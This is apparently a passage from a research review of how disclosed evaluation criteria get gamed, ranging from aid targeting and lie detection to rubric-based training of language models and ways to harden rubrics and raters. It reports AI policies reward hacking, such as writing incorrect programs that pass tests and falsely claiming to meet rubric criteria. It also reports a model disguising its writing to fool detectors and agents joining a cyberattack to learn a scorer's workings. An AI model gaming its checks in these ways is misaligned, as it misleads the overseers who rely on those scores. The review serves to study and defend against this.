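The rule for income also explained less than 2% of the variation in people's incomes to begin with, so losing all of its validity would have raised its error by only about 1%. Nearly all of the extra error must have come from people's payments changing when their incomes hadn't. The average change in habits was worth only about 13 cents under the standard rule, far too little to explain the extra error. The remaining explanations are chance and uneven gaming, in which some people changed their habits a lot and others hardly at all. The researchers estimate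 that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change habits as someone at the 10th.

A designer can't always run an experiment like this before choosing criteria. The researchers also asked 177 people, from academics to online workers in the United States, to predict how much Kenyans would change each habit for money. These forecasters overestimated the gaming, but the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with those measured in the experiment. So asking around may be enough to learn which criteria are easiest to fake. The total damage is harder to predict. Based on the second stage, the researchers had expected a loss from openness of at most 4%, half of what they later measured.

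### When meeting the criterion takes the real thing

Governments in developing countries often can't observe incomes, so they use visible signs of poverty to decide who gets aid. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey. Families can lie on a form much more easily than they can give away a television, so an inspector who looked inside the house would be harder to fool, even with the same criterion.

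They also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. People reportedly hid their possessions and even borrowed children. The formula had gone to officials rather than families, so a designer has to consider everyone who could act on a rule, not just the people it judges.

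Longer lists of criteria don't necessarily help. According to a study by Niehaus and colleagues, adding more indicators of poverty can make aid less well targeted when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. A long rubric could have the same problem if raters have no time to check the extra criteria.

The criteria that held up best in these studies depend on something the person being judged doesn't control. A liar can invent a detail such as a dropped disc without help, but a checkable alibi needs a witness or a camera that was really there. Similarly, a phone owner needs other people to ring to receive fifty calls, which isn't true of sending fifty texts. These criteria are harder to fake but not impossible, since a friend can lie for a suspect or make the calls as a favour.

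In other cases, meeting the criterion produces the quality itself. If a school announces that the exam will cover fractions, pupils can raise their marks by learning fractions, which is what the school wants. Björkegren and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out of their model, because making more phone calls doesn't make anybody richer. When disclosure leads pupils to learn, it can be worthwhile even if it makes their ranking less informative, since pupils who have all learned fractions will get similar marks. An employer or lender who only wants to sort people doesn't get this benefit.

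A single criterion for AI-assisted work can lead people to improve the work or only to make it look better, depending on how raters check it. If people know that raters reward answers with named sources, the easiest way to score well is to add names. If they also know that a rater will open one source at random and reject the answer if that source doesn't support the claim, it becomes safer to find real sources. The second version of the criterion is worded almost the same, but it requires more work from the rater, who may have only three minutes.

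It also requires more of honest people. The truth-tellers in the verifiability experiments had walked around a campus where cameras, colleagues and card readers could back up their accounts. Someone who spent the same fifteen minutes alone in a park would have no checkable details to add, however clearly the interviewer explained the rule.

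## What language models do when told how they will be judged

People who learn the criteria still have to think of something to say, and liars have to worry that an interviewer will check it. A language model can rewrite a text in seconds, and usually nobody questions it about the details. In two experiments, researchers told a model how people would judge its writing and then had people judge the result. A brief hint let the model defeat a rule based on a single cue, but a model given a long list of signs still failed to fool a group of experienced readers.

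### Rewriting stories for raters who judge detail

Kleinberg and colleagues used 505 autobiographical stories. Of these, 243 described something that had happened to the writer in the past six months. The other 262 came from people who had read a short summary of somebody else's experience and made up the rest. Language models then rewrote only the invented stories.

In the first study, 981 people rated ten stories each. Some rated how truthful the stories were, and others only how detailed. They knew that some stories were invented, but not that a model had rewritten some of them. In the second study, all 302 people rated detail. The figures below are Cohen's d for the difference between true and invented stories, and are positive when the true stories scored higher.

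| Version of the invented stories | Raters judged truthfulness | Raters judged only detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to convince people | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten for raters who judge detail | not tested | −0.04 |
| Rewritten to fool a text classifier | not tested | 0.36 |

On the original stories, direct judgement was no better than chance and the detail rule helped a little. Its d of 0.30 means that a true story outscores an invented one about 58% of the time. The effect was about three times as large in the experiments with students' alibis. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it was smaller here because memories up to six months old contain less detail and a summary of a real event helps a liar. Part of the gap may also be statistical, because most of the earlier studies averaged each rater's scores over several statements before computing d, which removes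 some noise.

When the rewriting model knew that raters would judge detail, the rule stopped working, but its performance fell only to the level at which direct judgement had started. An employer whose detail rule leaked would lose its benefit, but would not clearly end up worse off than if raters had judged truthfulness all along.

Raters might have done worse without the rule. When the model had only a general instruction to convince people, raters who judged truthfulness directly rated the invented stories as more truthful than the true ones. The model could evidently write convincingly without a published rule to exploit. Nobody directly judged the truthfulness of the stories written for the detail rule, so we don't know whether the rule or direct judgement would have worked better on them.

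It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from knowing the rule. The closest comparison is between the general instruction, which scored 0.21 with GPT-4-turbo rewriting, and the hint about detail, which scored −0.04 with the newer GPT-4o. The change of model could explain some of that difference, which is not significant by the paper's own test. The difference between −0.04 and 0.36 is much firmer, but it compares a model aiming at people with one aiming at a classifier. It therefore shows that the target matters, but not how much disclosing the rule adds.

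Kleinberg and colleagues say that even the general rewriting made the detail rule ineffective, because 0.21 was not significantly above zero. That seems too strong, since the study can't distinguish 0.21 from the original 0.30 either. They also tried a version based on research about how liars behave. The paper gives a d of 0.09 for the detail rule on that version, but the average scores in the same table imply about 0.23.

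In the second study, the rule failed partly because invented stories scored higher for detail and partly because true stories scored lower. Invented stories averaged 6.93 out of 10 when the model was aiming at human raters and 6.53 when it was aiming at the classifier. The true stories were identical in both cases but averaged 6.87 and 7.07. Their lower scores account for about a third of the lost difference between true and invented stories. This drop may be chance, or true stories may look less detailed beside embellished ones. If the second explanation is right, faking lowers honest writers' scores.

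The rewritten stories aimed at human raters averaged 242 words, compared with 360 for the true stories, yet raters found them just as detailed. Word count would have separated the two groups quite well (d = 0.83), but only because there was no incentive to fake length.

The classifier had a similar weakness. Its accuracy fell from 64% on the original stories to 51% when the model had information about the words the classifier relied on. When the model was aiming at human raters instead, the classifier's accuracy barely changed, at 63%.

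These results may understate what a model can do, because it had one attempt at each story and no feedback. A model in training gets feedback on many thousands of outputs, and could keep adding detail until invented stories scored higher than true ones. But raters who know that a model may have added detail might read more sceptically.

### Giving the writer the experts' own list

Experienced readers were much harder to fool, though their task was different. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had freelancers decide whether articles came from a person or an AI model. Each of the five experiments used 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 model-written articles with the same titles.

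Four of the freelancers, who seldom or never used language models for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five others, who often used them for writing or editing, caught 93% of the AI articles in the first experiment and flagged only 3% of the human ones, with no training or feedback.

After four experiments, the researchers paid these five experts to write down the signs they looked for. They gave the combined list to o1-pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and told it to write articles that would fool a reader using the list. The table compares the results with those of the previous experiment, in which o1-pro wrote without the list. All figures are out of 30.

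| Judge | AI articles caught, writer without the list | AI articles caught, writer with the list | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 29 | 27 | 2 → 7 |
| Expert 2 | 27 | 26 | 3 → 3 |
| Expert 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Expert 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Expert 5 | 28 | 28 | 0 → 0 |
| Majority of the five experts | 29 | 30 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o, judging without the list | 17 | 2 | 1 → 1 |
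| GPT-4o, judging with the list | 24 | 1 | 2 → 1 |

A majority of the experts classified each of the 60 articles correctly. Individually, the experts caught 79% of the AI articles before the writer had the list and 74% afterwards. They were also less confident afterwards, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven human articles, up from two. The two experiments used different human articles, so this increase may be chance, but disclosure could also have contributed by making AI articles harder to spot and readers more suspicious of human writers.

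GPT-4o did far worse. When the writer didn't have the list, giving it to GPT-4o raised the number of articles it caught from 17 to 24. Once the writer had the list too, GPT-4o caught only one article (3.3%) with the list and two without it, so the list itself doesn't explain the drop. More likely, GPT-4o relied on much the same surface features with or without the list, and the writer had removed them.

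The experts' explanations suggest that they held up better because they relied more on other signs when telltale vocabulary became scarcer. They mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for the earlier o1-pro articles and in 42% for the disguised ones. The writer also hadn't removed every sign on the list, and some of its attempts to seem human created new oddities. The experts could also notice things that weren't on the list, which includes only signs that experts can describe in advance.

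Like the human judges, Pangram, a commercial detector trained for this task, remained accurate. It caught 27 or 29 of the disguised articles, depending on its settings, but wrongly flagged two or three of the human-written ones.

### Expertise, different cues and voting

The experts' perfect score reflects their experience, the different signs they looked for, and the rule that three of the five had to agree. Russell and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, but their figures allow rough estimates of their effects.

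Experience seems to matter most. If five readers as inaccurate as the inexperienced ones had voted, and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have caught about 62% of AI articles and wrongly flagged about 53% of human ones as AI, barely better than one such reader alone. Experts 4 and 5 did very well on their own.

Voting mainly protected the group from the errors of Expert 3, who took informal language as a sign of a human writer and was misled by o1-pro's informal writing. Expert 3 had caught all 30 articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier experiment, so past accuracy did not predict this failure. Most of the decline came before the writer had the list, when Expert 3 caught only five articles. A cue can stop working because a new model happens to write differently, even if nobody has told the model about the cue.

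A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Given the five experts' individual scores on the disguised articles, a majority vote would catch about 97% of the articles if the experts' mistakes were unrelated, which is close to the 100% the actual vote caught. Five copies of Expert 3 would have caught none. In their explanations, one expert paid particular attention to quotations and another to the flow of the article. This fits the idea that the vote worked because the experts used different cues, although the explanations they gave with their verdicts don't prove what caused those verdicts.

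Five experts are expensive for a company with many outputs to rate. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article per reader, or $10 for each majority verdict. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from five people and 30 disguised articles by one model.

### Newer models and newer judges

Studies from 2026 confirm that most people are poor at telling AI text from human text, but they provide little evidence about experienced readers judging a model that has been given their list. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell human articles from those of six language models, including small ones. People who reported more expertise in the domain were more accurate (r = 0.35), which would account for about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

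People who know a subject don't necessarily know how models write about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments on whether people can recognise AI-written work. In one, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, university instructors were close to chance at telling whether a machine had written questions for students. A company that hires doctors or economists to rate answers can't assume that they will recognise the models' habits.

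In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at spotting survey answers that respondents had got from a language model. The paper attributes this to respondents making little effort to hide their use of a model, and warns that the method may not keep working.

AI judges have improved far more than people have. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked 72 models whether a human or an AI had written a text, without giving them a list of signs. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 94% of the time. GPT-4o's failure in the earlier experiment is therefore a poor guide to current AI judges. But most of the collections paired human texts with ordinary AI ones, so the 94% doesn't show how well the new judges would do against a writer who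 had studied their methods.

Desai and colleagues also tested dates, which are very easy to fake. A text that mentions only dates before 2022 looks too old for a language model to have written it, and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave this as a reason. The researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. The three strongest judges in this test each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who came up with the ideas. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about the ideas. Strong judges can apparently mention a cue without depending on it, so it may not be possible to tell from a judge's explanation how easily a false date would fool it.

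These experiments all concern where a text came from, which a model can't change by rewriting it. A model can't make an invented story true by adding detail or an AI article human by changing the wording, so every successful change is gaming. Quality is different, because a model that learns raters want well-supported answers might find better support. Experiments on authorship can therefore measure only the harm from telling a model how it will be judged, and evidence of any benefit has to come from tasks in which the model can improve its work.

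### Showing a policy its rubric during training

In ordinary rubric training, the policy doesn't see the criteria that the judge model uses. This can slow learning, because the policy gets no reward for a criterion until it happens to meet it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, addressed this by showing the policy some of the rubric early in training and then withdrawing it.

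The policy writes eight answers to each question. The first prompt contains the most criteria, the last contains none, and the others fall in between. The share of the rubric in the prompt for answer i is

$$\frac{8-i}{7} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}}$$

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. With a rubric of 14 criteria, the eight prompts would at first contain 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. The second factor is about 0.92 when training is 18% complete and 0.08 when it is 22% complete, so the help disappears quite suddenly. When developers update the policy, they treat every answer as if the policy had written it without the rubric, which teaches it to write such answers unaided.

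The table shows results for a policy with 7 billion parameters. HealthBench-500 consists of 500 HealthBench questions that the researchers kept out of training. MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 61.8 |
| Rubric never shown to the policy | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Full rubric shown throughout | 36.8 | 57.9 |
| Rubric shown early, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 63.5 |

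A policy that always saw the rubric did much worse than one that never saw it. Zhou and colleagues think the first policy came to depend on the guidance instead of learning to answer the original question. But constantly reminding a policy of its objective improved its results on reasoning tests in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which introduced the method behind the "shown throughout" row. Correct answers are easier to define on such tests, and a short description of the objective may be easier to absorb than a different rubric for every question.

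Showing the rubric early raised the HealthBench score by 33 points over the untrained model, but raised the exam score by less than 2. This may be partly because the exam has a different format from the training questions. But HealthBench grades answers by rubric, so some of its gain could come from learning what rubrics tend to reward.

A later study, *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the method much less useful. It compared training with a rubric that was visible early on to ordinary training with a hidden rubric, using eight tests of writing, conversation, health and science. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 57.1 before training, 67.2 after training with the hidden rubric, and 58.9 after training with the rubric that was visible early on. The latter training reduced its creative writing score from 64.9 to 42.8.

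Hou and colleagues blame the practice of comparing answers written with the rubric and answers written without it in a single group. Suppose two answers written without the rubric score 0.5 and 0.6, and two written with it score 0.8 and 0.9. The group's average is 0.7, so training discourages both answers written without the rubric. If those two were compared only with each other, their average would be 0.55 and training would encourage the one that scored 0.6.

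Their own method keeps the two kinds of answer apart. The policy first writes several answers without help. The developers then rank each criterion by its weight multiplied by the number of answers that missed it, so a 5-point criterion that six answers missed (30) ranks above a 2-point criterion that eight missed (16). They show the policy only the highest-ranked criteria and have it try again. The policy learns from a new answer only if that answer scores higher on the whole rubric than the unaided answers did on average. The developers remove this help once it no longer adds much.

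This raised the average to 70.5, compared with 67.2 for the hidden rubric. Scores on the multiple-choice tests MedQA and GPQA-Diamond were also more than 3 points higher. Padding can't produce a correct choice, so at least part of the improvement was probably real. But each team reports that its own method works best, and the teams used different models and training data. The results suggest only that brief, selective access to the criteria can help a policy learn, while constant access may make it dependent on them.

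The comparisons above measure test scores, which can rise through better work, gaming or both, so they don't settle whether visible criteria lead to more gaming than hidden ones. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is given the rubric, and then having people who don't know the rubric judge both copies' answers.

There is some evidence that policies learn a rubric even when it is hidden from them. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw their criteria, but their outputs became more like what they would have written if shown the criteria. With a weak judge, this shift stopped partway through training while the reward kept rising. One interpretation is that a policy shown the criteria learns what the developer wants, whereas a policy trained on the rewards also learns what a careless judge will accept. Hiding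 the criteria does not prevent the latter.

Showing models the criteria has its own risks. The small model that learned to state that its answers met the rubric had first imitated a larger model that had access to the rubric. That access seems to have encouraged claims of meeting the criteria as well as attempts to meet them.

### Models that look for the criteria themselves

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the model would know. But when OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack, their most common reason for joining was to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked. This finding comes from an investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

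A model can also act on a wrong belief about its scoring. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise of honesty had learned its beliefs about the grader from invented documents. If a model wrongly decides that raters reward confident answers, its answers may become more confident without scoring higher. Keeping the real criteria secret would not prevent this, and could leave the model more to guess about.

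## Ways to keep simple criteria useful under gaming

Keeping the criteria secret gives only limited protection, because a policy can learn them from its rewards or act on a guess about them. Developers can also make a criterion harder to fake, change it before the policy has learned to exploit it, or check the results by other means. Each measure has drawbacks, and most experiments on them used judge models instead of people.

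### Looking outside the output

In the worked model, making the cue half as easy to fake for every output would raise its correlation with quality from 0.50 to 0.63.

Faking is easy when raters look only at the output, because the policy controls everything in it. It is harder when the score depends on something the policy didn't write, such as the page behind a citation or the result of running a program. The alibi experiments used the same idea by counting only details that a witness or camera could confirm. But the outside evidence must also cover enough of the work. Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write incorrect programs that passed them.

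Raters rarely have time to check everything, but a spot check can be enough if the penalty is large. Suppose an honest answer earns 6 points and adding an invented source would raise that to 7. The rater opens one source at random and gives the answer no points if that source is fake. If the answer has five sources, including the fake one, cheating earns 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 points on average, which is less than the honest answer earns. If it has ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points, which is more. The policy could therefore weaken the check by adding real but unnecessary sources, unless the rater opens a fixed share of them.

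A judge model may also credit a criterion without checking for the evidence. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this on 1,000 answers that a judge had credited. A stronger model deleted everything that met one criterion but kept the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the stronger model deleted generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. The editing model may have missed some relevant content, but probably not in most of the answers. A company could give its human raters the same test before relying on a criterion.

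Fan and Yoon's method includes a check that is harder to satisfy with generic statements. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions using only the answer from the model being trained, and the researchers kept only questions that the reader couldn't answer without that text. The check still rewards an answer for containing facts, so they also lower the reward for padded answers.

### A simple rule for leaving the page

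Professional fact checkers have a habit that raters can use as a simple rule. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 fact checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. The historians and students were often misled by features that a website can easily manipulate, such as an official look. The fact checkers read "laterally", leaving the site and opening new tabs to see what others said about it.

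According to Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, the search aims to find out whether someone has already checked the claim, where it first appeared, and who is making it. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends turning such habits into decision aids as automatic as washing one's hands. Following this rule takes a rater much more work than scoring detail, though it is no harder to remember.

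Teaching the habit seems to work. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high-school students who had six one-hour lessons with 228 in regular classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online content was credible.

A brief reminder has much less effect. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) asked 3,003 people whether a Facebook post from an unfamiliar source was scientifically valid. Some first saw a pop-up explaining lateral reading, and some heard that a correct verdict would double their fee.

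| What people received | Correct verdicts | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment for accuracy | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

More people searched the way fact checkers do when shown the pop-up than when paid, but the pop-up's effect on correct verdicts may be due to chance. In an earlier experiment that included familiar sources, only 6.7% of people who saw the pop-up followed it when the post came from a trusted source, compared with 20% when the source was unknown. This is a bad sign for rating AI outputs, because a policy trained on approval learns to look trustworthy. Instructions should therefore require the check even when raters are not suspicious.

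Searching can also mislead people. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false news article, an increase of about a fifth. In a second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false. The effect was about as large several months after publication, when better information might have been available.

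The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable pages. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little credible information. Unreliable publishers copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases, so searching for those phrases turns up more unreliable stories. Fact checkers guard against this by looking through the search results before clicking on any. According to Stanford News (2017), some of the historians and students did read laterally but clicked indiscriminately on the top results.

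An invented statistic in an AI answer may raise the opposite problem, because nobody has repeated it and the search finds nothing. If raters accept claims the search can't confirm, the check is useless, but if they reject them all, they will penalise true but obscure facts. It may be best to make the AI cite a source, tell raters which kinds of source count, and have them open the one cited.

### Changing which criteria count

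*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, describes a training measure that takes fewer resources. At each step, the developers ignore a random part of each rubric when computing the reward, but keep at least three criteria. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 answers to a question, so the scores stay comparable.

A policy might learn, for example, that a tidy bulleted summary always earns the points for being "well-organized". If developers drop half the criteria each time, the summary earns them only about half the time. Dropout adds noise without changing which answers training favours on average, and it adds the most noise to answers that beat the others on a single criterion. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as a plausible but unestablished explanation of why the method works.

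GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, regularly graded answers to separate test questions, but its grades did not affect training. The table gives percentages for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's best score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
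| Stronger judge's score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges late in training | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who stopped at the peak would gain little from dropout. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge, while dropout requires no extra grading.

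The 1.9-point gain from dropout for the large medical policy is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers trained a smaller medical policy twice with the same dropout settings, its late scores differed by 3.1 points (26.2 and 23.1). The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, although it also comes from a single pair of runs.

Dropping about 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered. Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because if three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block. This improved late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain came from the smaller medical policy, and in an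 earlier pair of runs the block method did 1.1 points worse.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0. This weighting may have concentrated the pressure on criteria that the policy was already learning to game.

Human raters could work from a random half of a rubric too, and would have more time for each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* didn't test this.

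### Revising criteria as the policy changes

Dropout does not fix badly worded criteria. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. Under the rubric, the model should ask where the patient lives. If the criterion is worded only as "considers the patient's location", an answer may earn the points by noting that guidelines differ between regions.

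MetaRubric revises such criteria between stages of training. A model proposes a clearer wording after reading the policy's recent answers. The developers accept it only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel's verdicts on other answers and if a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed. Without that review, the criteria might drift towards whatever the policy already does. The method also gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, but never lets a minor requirement outweigh an essential one.

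Fan and Yoon tested the method on medical questions with fixed answers of yes, no or maybe. Accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than with the best of three other versions of GRPO, so a better training algorithm could provide most of the gain. They ran each set-up only once.

Training a new copy of a model on the finished rubric raised its accuracy score on a difficult set of HealthBench questions from 8.83 to only 9.04. Ordinary training with the original rubric reached 10.56, and the full method reached 13.02. Criteria revised to catch the mistakes a model makes late in training may be of little use to a model that is still making early ones. If so, developers can't revise a rubric once and reuse it to train new models.

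### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, one AI model plays the part of a policy that games the rubric:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that should pass every criterion.
2. A judge model checks that it does pass, and another confirms that it has a serious fault.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
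4. The judge model checks that the bad answer now fails, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the answer got full marks.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 70.1% of the time under rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, and 77.1% under the repaired ones. Most of this gain depended on the attacker writing the bad answers out in full, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when it just described possible faults. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

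Yang and colleagues argue that other methods, such as the online rubric elicitation of Rezaei and colleagues, refine criteria using whatever answers are available, which may not include any that exploit the rubric. That objection is weaker when the answers come from the policy being trained, because they will show the tricks the policy has actually found. An attacker can find only the faults it tries to exploit, and any mistakes made by the judge that confirms them end up in the rubric.

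The idea is easy to apply to instructions for human raters. For instance, before asking them to score specificity, a company could have someone write a specific but false answer and see how many points it gets.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can separate good answers from bad ones and still be a poor guide for training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that scoring errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers.

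The earlier formula for a fully trained policy helps explain why. In this invented example, β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, is 0.1, and the first row of results uses the correct rewards.

| | Poor answers | Good answers | Excellent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Correct reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share after training | 1% | 26% | 74% |
| Share if poor answers get 0.3 too much | 14% | 22% | 64% |
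| Share if good answers get 0.3 too much | 0.1% | 87% | 12% |

Both errors are the same size, but overrating the good answers does much more damage, because it makes them indistinguishable from the excellent ones.

Excellent answers are rare before training, so Zhang and colleagues take examples from stronger models or have a model rewrite existing answers. A reward model trained directly on such examples may learn irrelevant features of the style of the model that wrote them. A rubric can leave out those features, so the researchers base its criteria on comparisons between diverse, very good answers. They report that this substantially reduced the harm from training too hard on an imperfect reward.

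Yang and colleagues included this method when they trained three small policies. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with a reference model's, and the table gives the length-corrected win rates.

| Policy | Before training | Unrefined rubric | *Chasing the Tail* | *Rubric Armor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
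| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Both methods did better than the unrefined rubric for all three policies, but the benefit almost disappeared for the strongest policy. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, *Chasing the Tail* raised the win rate by 12.3 points before correcting for length, but only 3.0 points after. A rival team ran this comparison, which didn't directly measure gaming during training.

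### Keeping a holistic check out of training

Even with these measures, a score can rise without the work getting better, so developers also need a check that isn't part of the reward. Holistic judgement suits this check because raters can notice faults that nobody thought to list, as the panel did in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Checking against criteria can also help if the judge is better. In medicine without dropout, the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at about step 240 of training, while those given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

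Such a check loses some of its independence when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they have 20 equally good versions of a model, and a panel's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average appear 3.7 points better than it is. Fresh ratings would reveal this, since the error is random.

New raters won't catch a bias they share with the original raters. If people mistake length for substance, they will tend to choose a long-winded version, and a new panel with the same bias will approve the choice. Jakesch and colleagues were able to exploit raters' shared mistakes just by selecting drafts, without further training.

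The check should become unreliable more slowly than a reward does, though. Choosing between 20 versions reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits about the panel's tastes, whereas training uses thousands of scores. Using the check occasionally, such as to decide when to stop, therefore does limited harm. MetaRubric uses its reference panel more heavily, because the panel's verdicts decide which revisions enter the reward. That panel can no longer independently test the finished model, but the questions with fixed answers still can.

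### Giving raters AI help

Raters might catch more errors if an AI model helped them by pointing out flaws or gathering evidence. In an early experiment, Anthropic's *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* found that people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions much better than the model alone or people working without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less hopeful explanation. Some participants seem to have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it wouldn't help raters find errors in unfamiliar material.

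Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In their first study, 192 people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after chatting with the model. They would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group wasn't clearly more accurate overall, but it was right more often than the other half when the model was wrong, which is when a rater is most needed.

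People in the second study had much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. In the first of two waves, the list made people significantly less accurate, at 72% against 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

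The form of help may matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and the majority of several raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of raters. Letting the majority of raters decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

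The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the hard sentences. Only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With a majority vote and the evidence-only help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

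This benefit didn't last. By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters only the evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. A company therefore needs to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

The models in Recchia and colleagues' studies are now old, and current ones may provide better criticism. Current models are also right more often, so it is harder for raters to do better than trusting them. Overall accuracy then becomes a poor measure of raters, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will be 95% accurate without catching any errors. Neither team trained a policy on the assisted ratings. Such a policy could learn to make errors that both the rater and the assistant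 miss.

### Which remedy suits which use

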